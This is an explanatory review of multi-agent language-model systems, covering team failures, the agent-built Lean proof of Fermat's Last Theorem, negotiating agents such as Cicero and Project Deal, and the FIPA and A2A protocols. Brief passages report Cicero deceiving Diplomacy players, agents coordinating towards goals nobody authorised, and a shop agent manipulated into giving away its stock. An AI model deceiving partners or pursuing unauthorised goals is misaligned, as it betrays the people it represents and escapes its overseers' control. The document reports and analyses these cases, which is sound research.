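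*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team, each given the same number of tokens to reason with. The questions require several linked facts, such as where the architect of a particular building was born. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent over four models and two sets of questions. The best teams, a pair of debaters and a pipeline, averaged 38.0 and 37.6 per cent. Teams did better than the single agent with only 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement.

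They also argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that has read everything the team has read can, at its best, do at least as well as the team at its best. Each agent in a team writes its messages from what it has read, so the single agent could write the same messages to itself and then do whatever the recipients would have done. Planning theory similarly treats agents that can communicate freely as one agent with all their observations.

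The argument depends on one agent being able to take in all the information and make full use of it. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to match a single agent on such texts, because workers can filter the material. The argument also doesn't apply to information that one agent isn't allowed to have, such as another company's list of parcels. Nor does it account for time, and finishing sooner is often the reason for using a team.

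### Why teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure in records of what teams had done. Human experts studied 150 records and sorted the failures into 14 types. Agreement between the experts was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the same classification to more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks for building teams.

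*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the teams failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework. Agents most often failed by repeating a step (15.7 per cent), acting against their own reasoning (13.2 per cent) or not realising that the job was finished (12.4 per cent). *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) cites the classification's finding that 37 per cent of failures came from misalignment or poor coordination between agents. The rest came from the design of the system or inadequate checking of results.

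So most of the failures were not failures of coordination in this sense. A lone agent can also repeat a step or ignore its own reasoning. Frameworks that assigned one agent to check the work had fewer failures, though they also differed from the rest in other ways.

Each arrangement also has its own weak points. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams estimating probabilities. In a group of equals that criticised each other's work, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a pipeline, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. These single cases illustrate how such failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

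### A very long proof

According to Anthropic, dozens of agents running on its model Claude took 11 days in August 2026 to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected the work to take them years. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

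Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built with others. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory involved, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The work went roughly like this:

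1. **Post a statement.** An agent adds a theorem to the shared graph, which records what depends on what. A description in ordinary language helps other agents find the theorem and reuse it.
2. **Check the statement.** Other agents usually check that it is true as written before anyone tries to prove it.
3. **Choose a job.** Agents consult the graph to decide what to prove next.
4. **Check the proof.** Lean accepts the proof or rejects it, and the graph shows which theorems are finished.

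If theorem C follows from A and B, one agent can derive C while others are still proving A and B. That work is wasted if A turns out to be false. The second step helped avoid this waste by catching several false statements early.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes extracts from the agents' reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan, and the other agreed and dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma estimated to take "days" depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

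People occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon, and offered encouragement. They wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents took their plan from a simplified published version of Wiles's argument, built on a large existing library, and adapted 106 files from two other projects. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what this kind of computer checking can now do.

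The Fermat proof suits a team unusually well because it splits into thousands of parts and Lean checks every one, so no agent has to trust another's competence. A report on suppliers has no such checker. A single agent might have needed fewer tokens for the proof, but work that keeps 24 agents busy for 11 days would take one of them nearly nine months.

### Agents with nobody in charge

A market has no coordinator and no shared list of jobs. Prices can partly replace them, because sellers can infer from a rising price where there is unmet demand. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested whether language-model agents would use prices this way. They put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The simulation had 762 businesses and tracked every rupee. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses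 and could change prices and wages.

The researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy runs, but total wages were only 3 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3 per cent of their menu items in both cases. In another test, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, they still had 96.7 per cent of the money. People typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall, although studies of people usually cover months.

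These results don't show that such agents can't run a market. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly by design, and they didn't test the effect of reminding owners that they could raise wages. Owners had a tool for setting prices but used it only about 18 times in a run with some 28,000 actions. The main model was fairly small, with 27 billion parameters. Replacing it with another small model cut median wealth by 23 per cent, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

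The agents were just as slow to adapt socially. Between 94 and 97 per cent of their invitations to talk failed, mainly because the designers had limited the number of conversations an agent could be in. The agents kept sending invitations despite thousands of error messages about this limit.

Agreement is much easier when any choice will do, as when two drivers need only pick the same side of the road. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues tested this with groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. Nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for it, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

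Most models leaned towards the more popular option, so a small majority could grow until the whole group agreed. The strength of this tendency determined how large a group could reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000. These agents had no coordinator, but each could see everyone's choice, which is rarely possible in a large group. They also didn't have to divide any work or resist a wrong majority.

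De Marzo warns that agents which each behave well can settle on a harmful choice through conformity alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in an investigation published in August 2026 that agents have also coordinated towards goals that nobody had authorised. A shared record of remaining tasks is useful for almost any goal, so agents' skill at cooperation is no evidence that their principals would accept the goal.

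### Do these teams need the older research?

La Malfa and colleagues complain that research on language-model teams borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems and ignores its results. They make four main points:

- Developers train the models to answer users, not to deal with other agents. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, say much the same.
- Researchers build the agents' surroundings out of text, which suits language models but not other kinds of agent.
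- Agents usually take turns or work in parallel without interacting, whereas a real agent may receive new data before it has finished with the last batch. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that dealt with this. The agents also talk in ordinary language, which is costlier and more ambiguous than a message with a performative.
- Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the group that its members don't show alone, only a few define a clear way to measure it.

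Some of the critics, including Michael Wooldridge, helped to build the field whose literature they want people to read. Their counts support the charge that this literature is neglected, but do not show whether the neglect does any harm.

One reply is that general models make hand-written coordination rules unnecessary. On this view, a coordinator and a simple workflow are enough, and better models will fix the problems with memory and invention. The history of the older field gives this some support, since even STEAM's general rules for teams such as simulated helicopters depended on a designer's estimates. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem corrected each other in plain language.

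But those agents had failed until people gave them a shared graph, so they still needed structure from outside. The graph was a record of the work and a way to check it, closer to a blackboard than to a set of rules for teammates. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), expect that better models alone won't be enough, because even sophisticated individuals can fail badly in a flawed organisation. Classic rules, such as the duty to announce that a goal is finished, could plausibly help language-model teams, but this is untested because none of these studies adds such a rule to a team and measures the difference at equal cost.

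The reply is weaker when agents have different owners, because classic results about incentives don't depend on the agents being simple. A more capable model may understand its partners better, but that gives it no reason to be honest with them, and it may also be better at hiding a parcel.

Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026), in *LLM-X*, adapt an older design, the contract net, for personal assistants that represent different people. One agent calls for proposals, and a policy determines whether it accepts the first valid offer or waits for all of them. Waiting produced more complete rounds but also more messages. The 5 to 12 bidders in their tests were scripted programs that answered within a few milliseconds, so the tests show that the exchange can carry the messages but not how language models would bid.

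## Trials in which agents bargain with people or for them

Most of the agents described so far have dealt only with other programs, and researchers have usually specified their preferences exactly. Adding people makes negotiation harder, because an agent has to cope with how people actually bargain when it negotiates with a customer, or find out what the customer wants when it negotiates for one.

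### Optimal strategies against real people

Sarit Kraus and her colleagues have been testing agents against people since the 1990s. In work that led to *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (2008), they had people negotiate with an agent in simulated international crises. When the agent followed an equilibrium strategy, people often became frustrated and the talks ended without a deal.

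Suppose an agent and a person have €100 to divide. The agent makes one offer, and if the person refuses, both get nothing. The best strategy against a purely self-interested person is to offer €1, because they would accept it. But real people often refuse offers they find insulting. The acceptance rates in the table are invented to illustrate how these refusals affect the agent's average gain.

| Offer to the person | Chance that the person accepts | Agent's average gain |
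|---|---|---|
| €1 | 10% | €9.90 |
| €20 | 50% | €40 |
| €40 | 95% | €57 |

The agent does best here by offering €40, but it can know this only from data about people. Longer negotiations are more complicated because people expect the other side to answer a concession with one of its own, and they seldom reason backwards from the last round.

Raz Lin, Kraus and colleagues therefore built an agent that doesn't assume a perfectly rational opponent, which they describe in *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information using an automated agent* (2008). The agent starts with a few possible types of opponent and updates their probabilities after each message. It then scores every offer twice, once for its benefit to the agent and once for its likely appeal to the opponent, and favours the offer whose lower score is highest. If three offers score (9, 2), (7,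 6) and (4, 8), it prefers (7, 6).

They tested the agent on people in two scenarios, a job negotiation and talks between Britain and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. It reached more agreements than people playing the same roles, and in most cases its deals were significantly better for its own side. A later agent by Yinon Oshrat, Lin and Kraus did even better by learning from records of other people's negotiations, a method that suits an agent that negotiates with each person only once.

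A negotiating strategy that works with people in one country may not work in another. In *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures* (2011), Ya'akov Gal, Kraus and colleagues had an agent trade resources with people in the United States and Lebanon in a game where either side could break an agreement. The agent adapted to each partner and outperformed people in the United States, where it found offers that benefited it and that people would still accept. In Lebanon, it kept its agreements so reliably that people took advantage of it, and it did worse than people did.

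Equilibrium strategies sometimes succeed against people. *Human-computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (2017), by Galit Haim and colleagues, including Kraus, describes a game in which two sellers compete for one customer. In the United States, Israel and China, an agent following an equilibrium strategy beat people when it played the customer, but not when it played a seller. In equilibrium the contracts favour the customer, and a seller also depends on a human customer to choose sensibly.

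Agents built on language models can have the opposite fault from the agent that offers €1. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model running a small shop for the company's employees did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* journalists talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Each example is one shop whose customers were trying to trick it, but shops can expect some customers like that.

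### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The game Diplomacy became a test for language models in 2022. Kraus's early program Diplomat had also played it. Seven players each command a European power and can form and break alliances. They negotiate privately, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once.

In November 2022 a team at Meta published *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which describes a program called Cicero. In simplified form, Cicero worked like this:

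1. **Predict.** It used the board and its conversations to estimate what every player would do.
2. **Plan.** It looked for a good move for itself, and for moves by its partners that would suit both sides.
3. **Write.** A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 games turned the plan into a message.
4. **Filter.** Other programs removed messages that were nonsense or that would damage its own position.

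The planner did not simply look for the best moves against perfect players. A program that trains only against copies of itself can learn strategies that people don't understand, and then nobody will cooperate with it. Cicero's planner therefore gave each move a probability proportional to

(chance that a person would choose the move) × e^(value of the move ÷ λ).

The larger λ is, the more closely the program imitates people instead of pursuing value. Suppose people in some position support an ally 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent of the time, and attacking is worth 1 more than supporting. The formula raises the chance of an attack to 40 per cent with λ = 1 and to more than 99 per cent with λ = 0.1.

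Cicero played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for the others. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, so the games didn't test long and careful negotiation.

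Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to its partners. Its messages were supposed to match its plan at the time, but it could change the plan later without telling anyone. FIPA's definition of "agree" also allows an agent to change its plan later without telling anyone.

In *AI deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues argue that Cicero deceived other players rather than merely changing its mind. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a plan to move against England. It then promised to support England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this promise. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy, a game whose rules allow lying. Cicero's intentions are as hard to establish as any program's beliefs, but its messages and moves are on record, so anyone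 can check whether it broke its word.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) questioned how much Cicero's success depended on negotiation. They ran about two dozen further games, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was weak at persuasion and deception, and they concluded that it won mainly through strategy. Its 2022 scores are therefore good evidence that it played Diplomacy well, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade people. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Alexander Duffy and colleagues (2025), presents software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training.

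### A market for colleagues' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents represented people on both sides of every deal, whereas Cicero played against people. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. The agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without a fixed negotiation protocol and without consulting the employees again.

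The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The people they represented then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. These participants rated the deals as about equally fair to both sides, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

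| Measure | Effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher, possibly by chance |

These differences are large for items with an average price of about $20. In an extreme case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

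Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this $5.55 difference probably overstates the effect of the buyer's model. Anthropic estimates that changing the buyer's model changes the price of the same item by only $2.45, so much of the rest may reflect which items sold. Anthropic acknowledges that even its estimates for the same item could be too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities in the first place.

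Prices don't affect the pair's joint gains, but missed deals do, and the evidence on those is less clear. Opus users made more deals, but some of these might otherwise have gone to Haiku users.

Participants with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. Their average fairness rating was 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, attributes this to people being able to see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but Anthropic showed participants the results of all four versions and asked for a ranking. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

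Twenty-eight people are too few to settle the question. Even if 70 per cent of people really preferred their results with Opus, a standard test on a group this size would detect the preference only about half the time. The bundles also contained different things, so a person might reasonably have preferred a cheap lamp they wanted to a well-negotiated price for a bike.

In Anthropic's study, how people told their agents to bargain made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic took this into account, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. In the MIT competition, by contrast, warm and dominant instructions were associated with different results. Neither study assigned the instructions at random.

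The volunteers in Project Deal were colleagues at an AI company, spending money the company had given them. They had little reason to cheat each other, and one asked Claude not to come across as a haggler. Every agent was a Claude model, so the trial doesn't show how Claude would fare against another company's agent. Anthropic was studying its own products, which gave it unusual access but also an interest in the results. It did publish an unflattering result, that customers who get its cheaper model may be worse off without noticing.

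### What the agent doesn't know about its owner

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he already had that snowboard. Bargaining theory excludes such mistakes by assuming that an agent knows the value of every deal to its principal.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured this problem. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each person also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's.

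Ten books make 45 pairs. On average, an agent agreed with its owner about which book was better in 61 per cent of the pairs, or about 27. Random guessing would have matched the owner's choice in 22 or 23. Anthropic considers the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But people may not rank unfamiliar books consistently, so even a perfect interviewer might not reach 100 per cent.

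Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. For example, suppose Ann and Ben would each prefer the other's book. If each agent has a 61 per cent chance of recognising its owner's preference, and their errors are independent, both will see that the swap is worthwhile only 37 per cent of the time. Better haggling wouldn't help in the other 63 per cent of cases, because at least one agent would have its owner's preference wrong. If Ann and Ben each preferred to keep their own book, both agents would be wrong 15 per cent of the time and would make a swap that harmed both owners.

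Agents can therefore judge a deal to be Pareto-efficient and individually rational when their owners would judge it to be neither. Incentive-compatible rules don't solve this, because even an honest agent can report only what it knows.

An obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Before Ann's agent refuses the swap, it can ask whether she would rather have Ben's book. That takes one question, whereas putting all ten books in order takes at least 22 yes-or-no answers in the worst case. Tim Baarslag and Michael Kaisers (2017), in *The value of information in automated negotiation*, develop a method for weighing the burden a question puts on the user against the better deal it may bring. People want agents partly to avoid such questions, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves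 them.

Anthropic then repeated the book trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that agents told to be tough had a slight advantage. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners would like less so that everyone would get one.

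The agent was being generous with a book that wasn't its own. An owner who wanted the best possible deal could fairly call the agent disloyal, while one who cared about colleagues might have approved. The agent needs to know which kind of owner it has, and it can't infer this from a ranking of books.

### When one side has the better agent

People differ in bargaining skill, and agents could narrow the gap. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the analysis of the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that good models could give expert help to people who can't afford a negotiator or don't have time to learn. But she warned, 凤凰网 reports, that agents could reinforce existing advantages if the people with the most resources mostly have the strongest agents.

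Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, fear that the gap could grow with the number of deals. Agents can negotiate far more often than people can, so they may start haggling over things that people don't bother to negotiate now. A disadvantage that costs someone a few dollars on a second-hand lamp would matter much more if it applied to every purchase and bill.

One proposal is an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user gets the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents spend on shared resources, such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. The result should pass an *envy test*, meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

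Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for a fast computing slot and a dataset. The higher bidder for each item gets it and pays the amount the other bid.

| | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Computing slot | 70 | 40 |
| Data | 30 | 60 |

If both agents bid these values, Ann gets the slot for 40 credits and Ben gets the data for 30. Counting leftover credits, each values their own bundle at 130 and the other's at 100, so neither envies the other.

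Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not be enough, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly or make better use of what they buy. An agent that misunderstands its owner can also spoil the result. Suppose Ben's agent wrongly believes that he values the slot at 80 and the data at 20. It wins the slot for 70, and Ann gets the data for 20. Ben's bundle is now worth 70 to him, but Ann's would be worth 140. His agent believes that his bundle is worth 110 to him and that Ann's would be worth 100, so it concludes that he has no reason to envy her. Tomašev and colleagues allow the test to be applied to agents instead of users, but Project Swap suggests that the two versions could often give different answers.

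The auction also works only for resources that a community can share out. It wouldn't have helped the owner of the folding bike, because the bike was already private property and the buyer was spending real money.

Another approach is to use trading rules that depend less on skill at haggling, such as an auction in which honest bidding is the best choice. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that better technology doesn't remove the impossibility results about such rules, but only changes where the resulting losses fall. She traces how the main limit on market design has moved from traders' rationality to speed, then to control over the order of transactions, and now to how much participants can report about what they want. An agent trading books with only a five-minute interview to go on faces this last limit.

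Companies could also restrain their own agents. Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome, according to the *Financial Times*. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how to be loyal to a client without disregarding the other side's interests. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Such a document would help settle who authorised a bad deal, but it can't include preferences the user never thought to mention. If only one company restrains its agents, its users may get worse deals than other companies' users.

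A person can also keep the final decision. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* presents a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can bargain for someone, coach them, support their team or mediate between the parties. In their view, the most promising uses complement human judgment instead of replacing it. A coach could have warned the owner of the bike that $38 was low. But only some people will have the advantage of a good coach, and people can't approve each deal if agents make thousands of them.

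Most of these remedies leave out people who have no agent, which Tomašev and colleagues recognise as a weakness of their auction. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Walter Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products or academic papers. The models favoured descriptions written by language models over those written by people, and more so than human judges did. If the buyer's agent has the same bias, someone who writes their own advertisement may lose the sale before any bargaining begins.

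## Agent protocols in actual use, from FIPA to Agent2Agent

Anthropic employees' agents could trade with each other on Slack because one company had set up all the agents. Agents from unconnected companies first need an agreed way to find each other and exchange messages. The software industry has made two large attempts to provide one: FIPA's standards, from 1997, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025.

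### How far FIPA spread

European telecommunications companies were among FIPA's main founders in 1996 because, according to the essay *FIPA*, long-distance services always involve several countries and suppliers. *A World Of Peers* reports that FIPA ratified its first specifications in October 1997, and that several companies then began building platforms that followed them or adapting the ones they had.

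Besides messages, the FIPA standards cover a platform with a service that keeps track of its agents, a directory where agents advertise what they can do, and a service that delivers messages. JADE, the Java Agent Development Framework, provides all of this as open-source software. Bergenti, Poggi and colleagues describe three international projects that used it to manage companies' internal knowledge, link fixed and mobile networks, and combine web services. In *The First Twenty Years of Agent-Based Software Development with JADE*, Bergenti, Caire and colleagues cite a survey that places JADE among the most widely used tools for building agent systems, with users in industry, research and teaching. JADE could rank high among these tools even if few people build agent systems.

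Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that FIPA's agents never caught on across the open web. By their count, research on agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 of every 100,000 computer science publications.

### Why it didn't spread further

FIPA defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which *LAP* (2026) describes as impractical to implement and verify in production systems. This is at most part of the explanation, because a company could have used the message format and ignored the definitions, since nobody could check what its agents believed.

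Ontologies were a more practical obstacle. Somebody had to write and maintain the shared vocabulary, and companies with different vocabularies had to reconcile them. FIPA specified services to help with this, but *G2CP* (2026) reports that practical deployments often struggled to work together. Petrova and colleagues point to Agentcities, an experiment in which even agents that followed the standards needed extra agreements before they could cooperate. If two companies have to agree on what "large parcel" means, they can agree on a message format at the same time, so the public standard saves them little.

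Ordinary web services also competed strongly with FIPA agent platforms. Web services typically use simple requests that don't depend on earlier ones, while a FIPA conversation has many steps that both agents must remember. Programmers built bridges between the two, but a company could connect its programs with web requests alone, without an agent platform. Having to remember earlier steps can't by itself keep a protocol from being used, though, because A2A, which runs over the existing web, requires it too.

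Finally, there may have been little demand. Poslad, in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, observes that most multi-agent systems had a single developer and one kind of agent, so they didn't need a public standard. But developers may have built every agent themselves because connecting to anyone else's was too hard. Petrova and colleagues think the main problem was that individual agents couldn't do enough to be worth connecting.

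The evidence is most specific for ontologies and demand. A2A's later progress can't show which of the four conditions mattered, because they all changed at once. A2A's designers dropped the formal definitions, required no ontology and built on the web just as language models made agents far more useful.

### Tools and other agents

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server lists the jobs it can do, such as looking up road closures, and the information each job requires. The agent picks a job, supplies the information and gets a result.

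In April 2025 Google announced A2A, a protocol for handing work to another agent. Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, stresses that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, with its tools, memory, model and plans hidden. At the depot, B might use MCP to check a database of road closures and A2A to ask A to deliver a parcel.

The boundary is not strict, because a programmer can present an agent to other agents as if it were a tool. In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same team of agents with each protocol. One agent wrote a model of the objects in a piece of software, two others checked it for errors, and a fourth passed the criticism back until the model was acceptable. The MCP version was simpler, but the programmers had to write their own code to keep track of conversations and tasks. A2A did this for them but made the system substantially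 more complex. This was one small team with one owner, and for such a team the simpler choice may well be better.

### One delivery through A2A

Suppose A and B belong to different companies, and B wants A to deliver a parcel 3 km east by noon. Under version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, the delivery could go like this:

1. **Find the card.** B fetches A's *agent card*, a machine-readable file at a standard place on a company's website. B could also get the card from a private registry or from its own settings.
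2. **Read the card.** The card names the agent, describes its skills with example requests, and explains how to connect and log in. B learns that A delivers parcels under 20 kg.
3. **Send a message.** B logs in and writes, "Please deliver parcel 17 to 12 East Road by noon." A message can also contain files or structured data.
4. **Follow the task.** A could reply at once, but a delivery takes time, so it creates a *task* with its own number. The task's state changes from "submitted" to "working". A then finds that the building has two entrances, changes the state to "input required" and asks which one to use. B answers, and A resumes work.
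5. **Receive the result.** A delivers the parcel, sends a photo of the signed receipt as an *artifact* (A2A's term for a task's output) and changes the state to "completed".

Rijo (2026) lists the remaining states in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. "Authorisation required" pauses a task until the client supplies credentials. "Failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final, like "completed", and a task in a final state accepts no more messages. B can ask for the task's state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or have A notify it of changes.

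*LAP* calls the contract net a direct ancestor of this life cycle. In this example, however, B chose A from A's card, without an announcement or bids. B could ask several agents for a price and compare their answers, but it would have to explain in its own words what it wanted in a bid.

### Who uses it

A2A gained institutional support quickly. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is directed by the Linux Foundation and also looks after MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, and that it is in production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms.

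These are the project's own claims, and an organisation can support a standard without using it. In November 2026, Rijo reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. That figure depends heavily on which firms were included and what counts as use.

Public agent cards are another measure of use. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an independent catalogue, lists 421 providers with a card. The first count is probably too low, because it excluded cards missing any field that version 1.0 requires, and many agents still use an older format. Agents that serve only a company's own staff or partners also don't need a public card. But a public card doesn't show that anyone has ever given the agent a task.

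A2A also has competitors. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists half a dozen other agent protocols, including Agentic Resource Discovery, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026. She points out that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which ones they find. Forrester analyst David Mooter told her there was a "land grab". In advertising, according to Rijo, an industry body's model agents for buying and selling mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries.

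### What one team found missing

Eon, a company that manages cloud data, has an assistant called Buzz that answers employees' questions about their company's data. About twenty of its specialist agents run inside one program and don't need A2A. Three had to move out of that program: one that holds passwords Buzz shouldn't have, one with its own release schedule, and any agent that a customer might want to add. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, by one of Eon's engineers, describes what happened when the team connected them through version 0.3 of A2A.

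The agent card was the most useful part. Buzz reads a new agent's skills from its card and can start sending it questions without new code from Eon. The team would choose A2A again, mainly for this reason.

But A2A had no standard place to identify the person asking. At Eon's customers, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams, and employees have different rights to see data. If Buzz passes on a question under its own name, the specialist can't tell which definition or rights apply. The team put the employee's identity in the conversation number. This worked because Eon had written the agents on both sides, but version 1.0 of A2A advises against it unless the sender knows how the receiver will handle the number.

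The biggest gap was *provenance*, a record of where an answer came from. A specialist might reply that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, but a colleague can't check that number without knowing which data and definitions produced it. The team wrote its own A2A extension to carry this information.

Both gaps would matter more if the agents belonged to different companies. A may be willing to deliver for B's owner but not for a stranger using B's login. If B says that the western road is clear, A needs to know which report B is relying on. Otherwise, A can't object that the report is about another road.

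Eon's own agents have a common interest, and much of A2A's use could be in systems like this one. If so, wide adoption would be evidence that separately built programs can hand each other work, but little evidence about whether agents with mixed motives make good deals or keep them. Even where two companies' agents work together, it may be because the companies have signed a contract and hope for repeat business, which would have the same effect under any protocol.

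### FIPA and A2A field by field

The table compares the fields of a FIPA message with their nearest equivalents in A2A 1.0.

| FIPA | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Performative: one of 22 types of act | None. The same "send message" operation carries questions, requests and offers |
| Sender and receiver | A role (user or agent), plus the connection and login details |
| Content | Text, files, links or structured data |
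| Language: the formal notation of the content | The format of each part, such as text or an image. The text itself is usually ordinary language |
| Ontology: the vocabulary that defines the terms | None. The card describes skills in ordinary language |
| Protocol: for example, the contract net | One life cycle for all tasks |
| Directory on the agent's platform | Card on a website, in a private registry or in the client's settings |
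| Meaning defined by beliefs and intentions | Meaning left to the agents |

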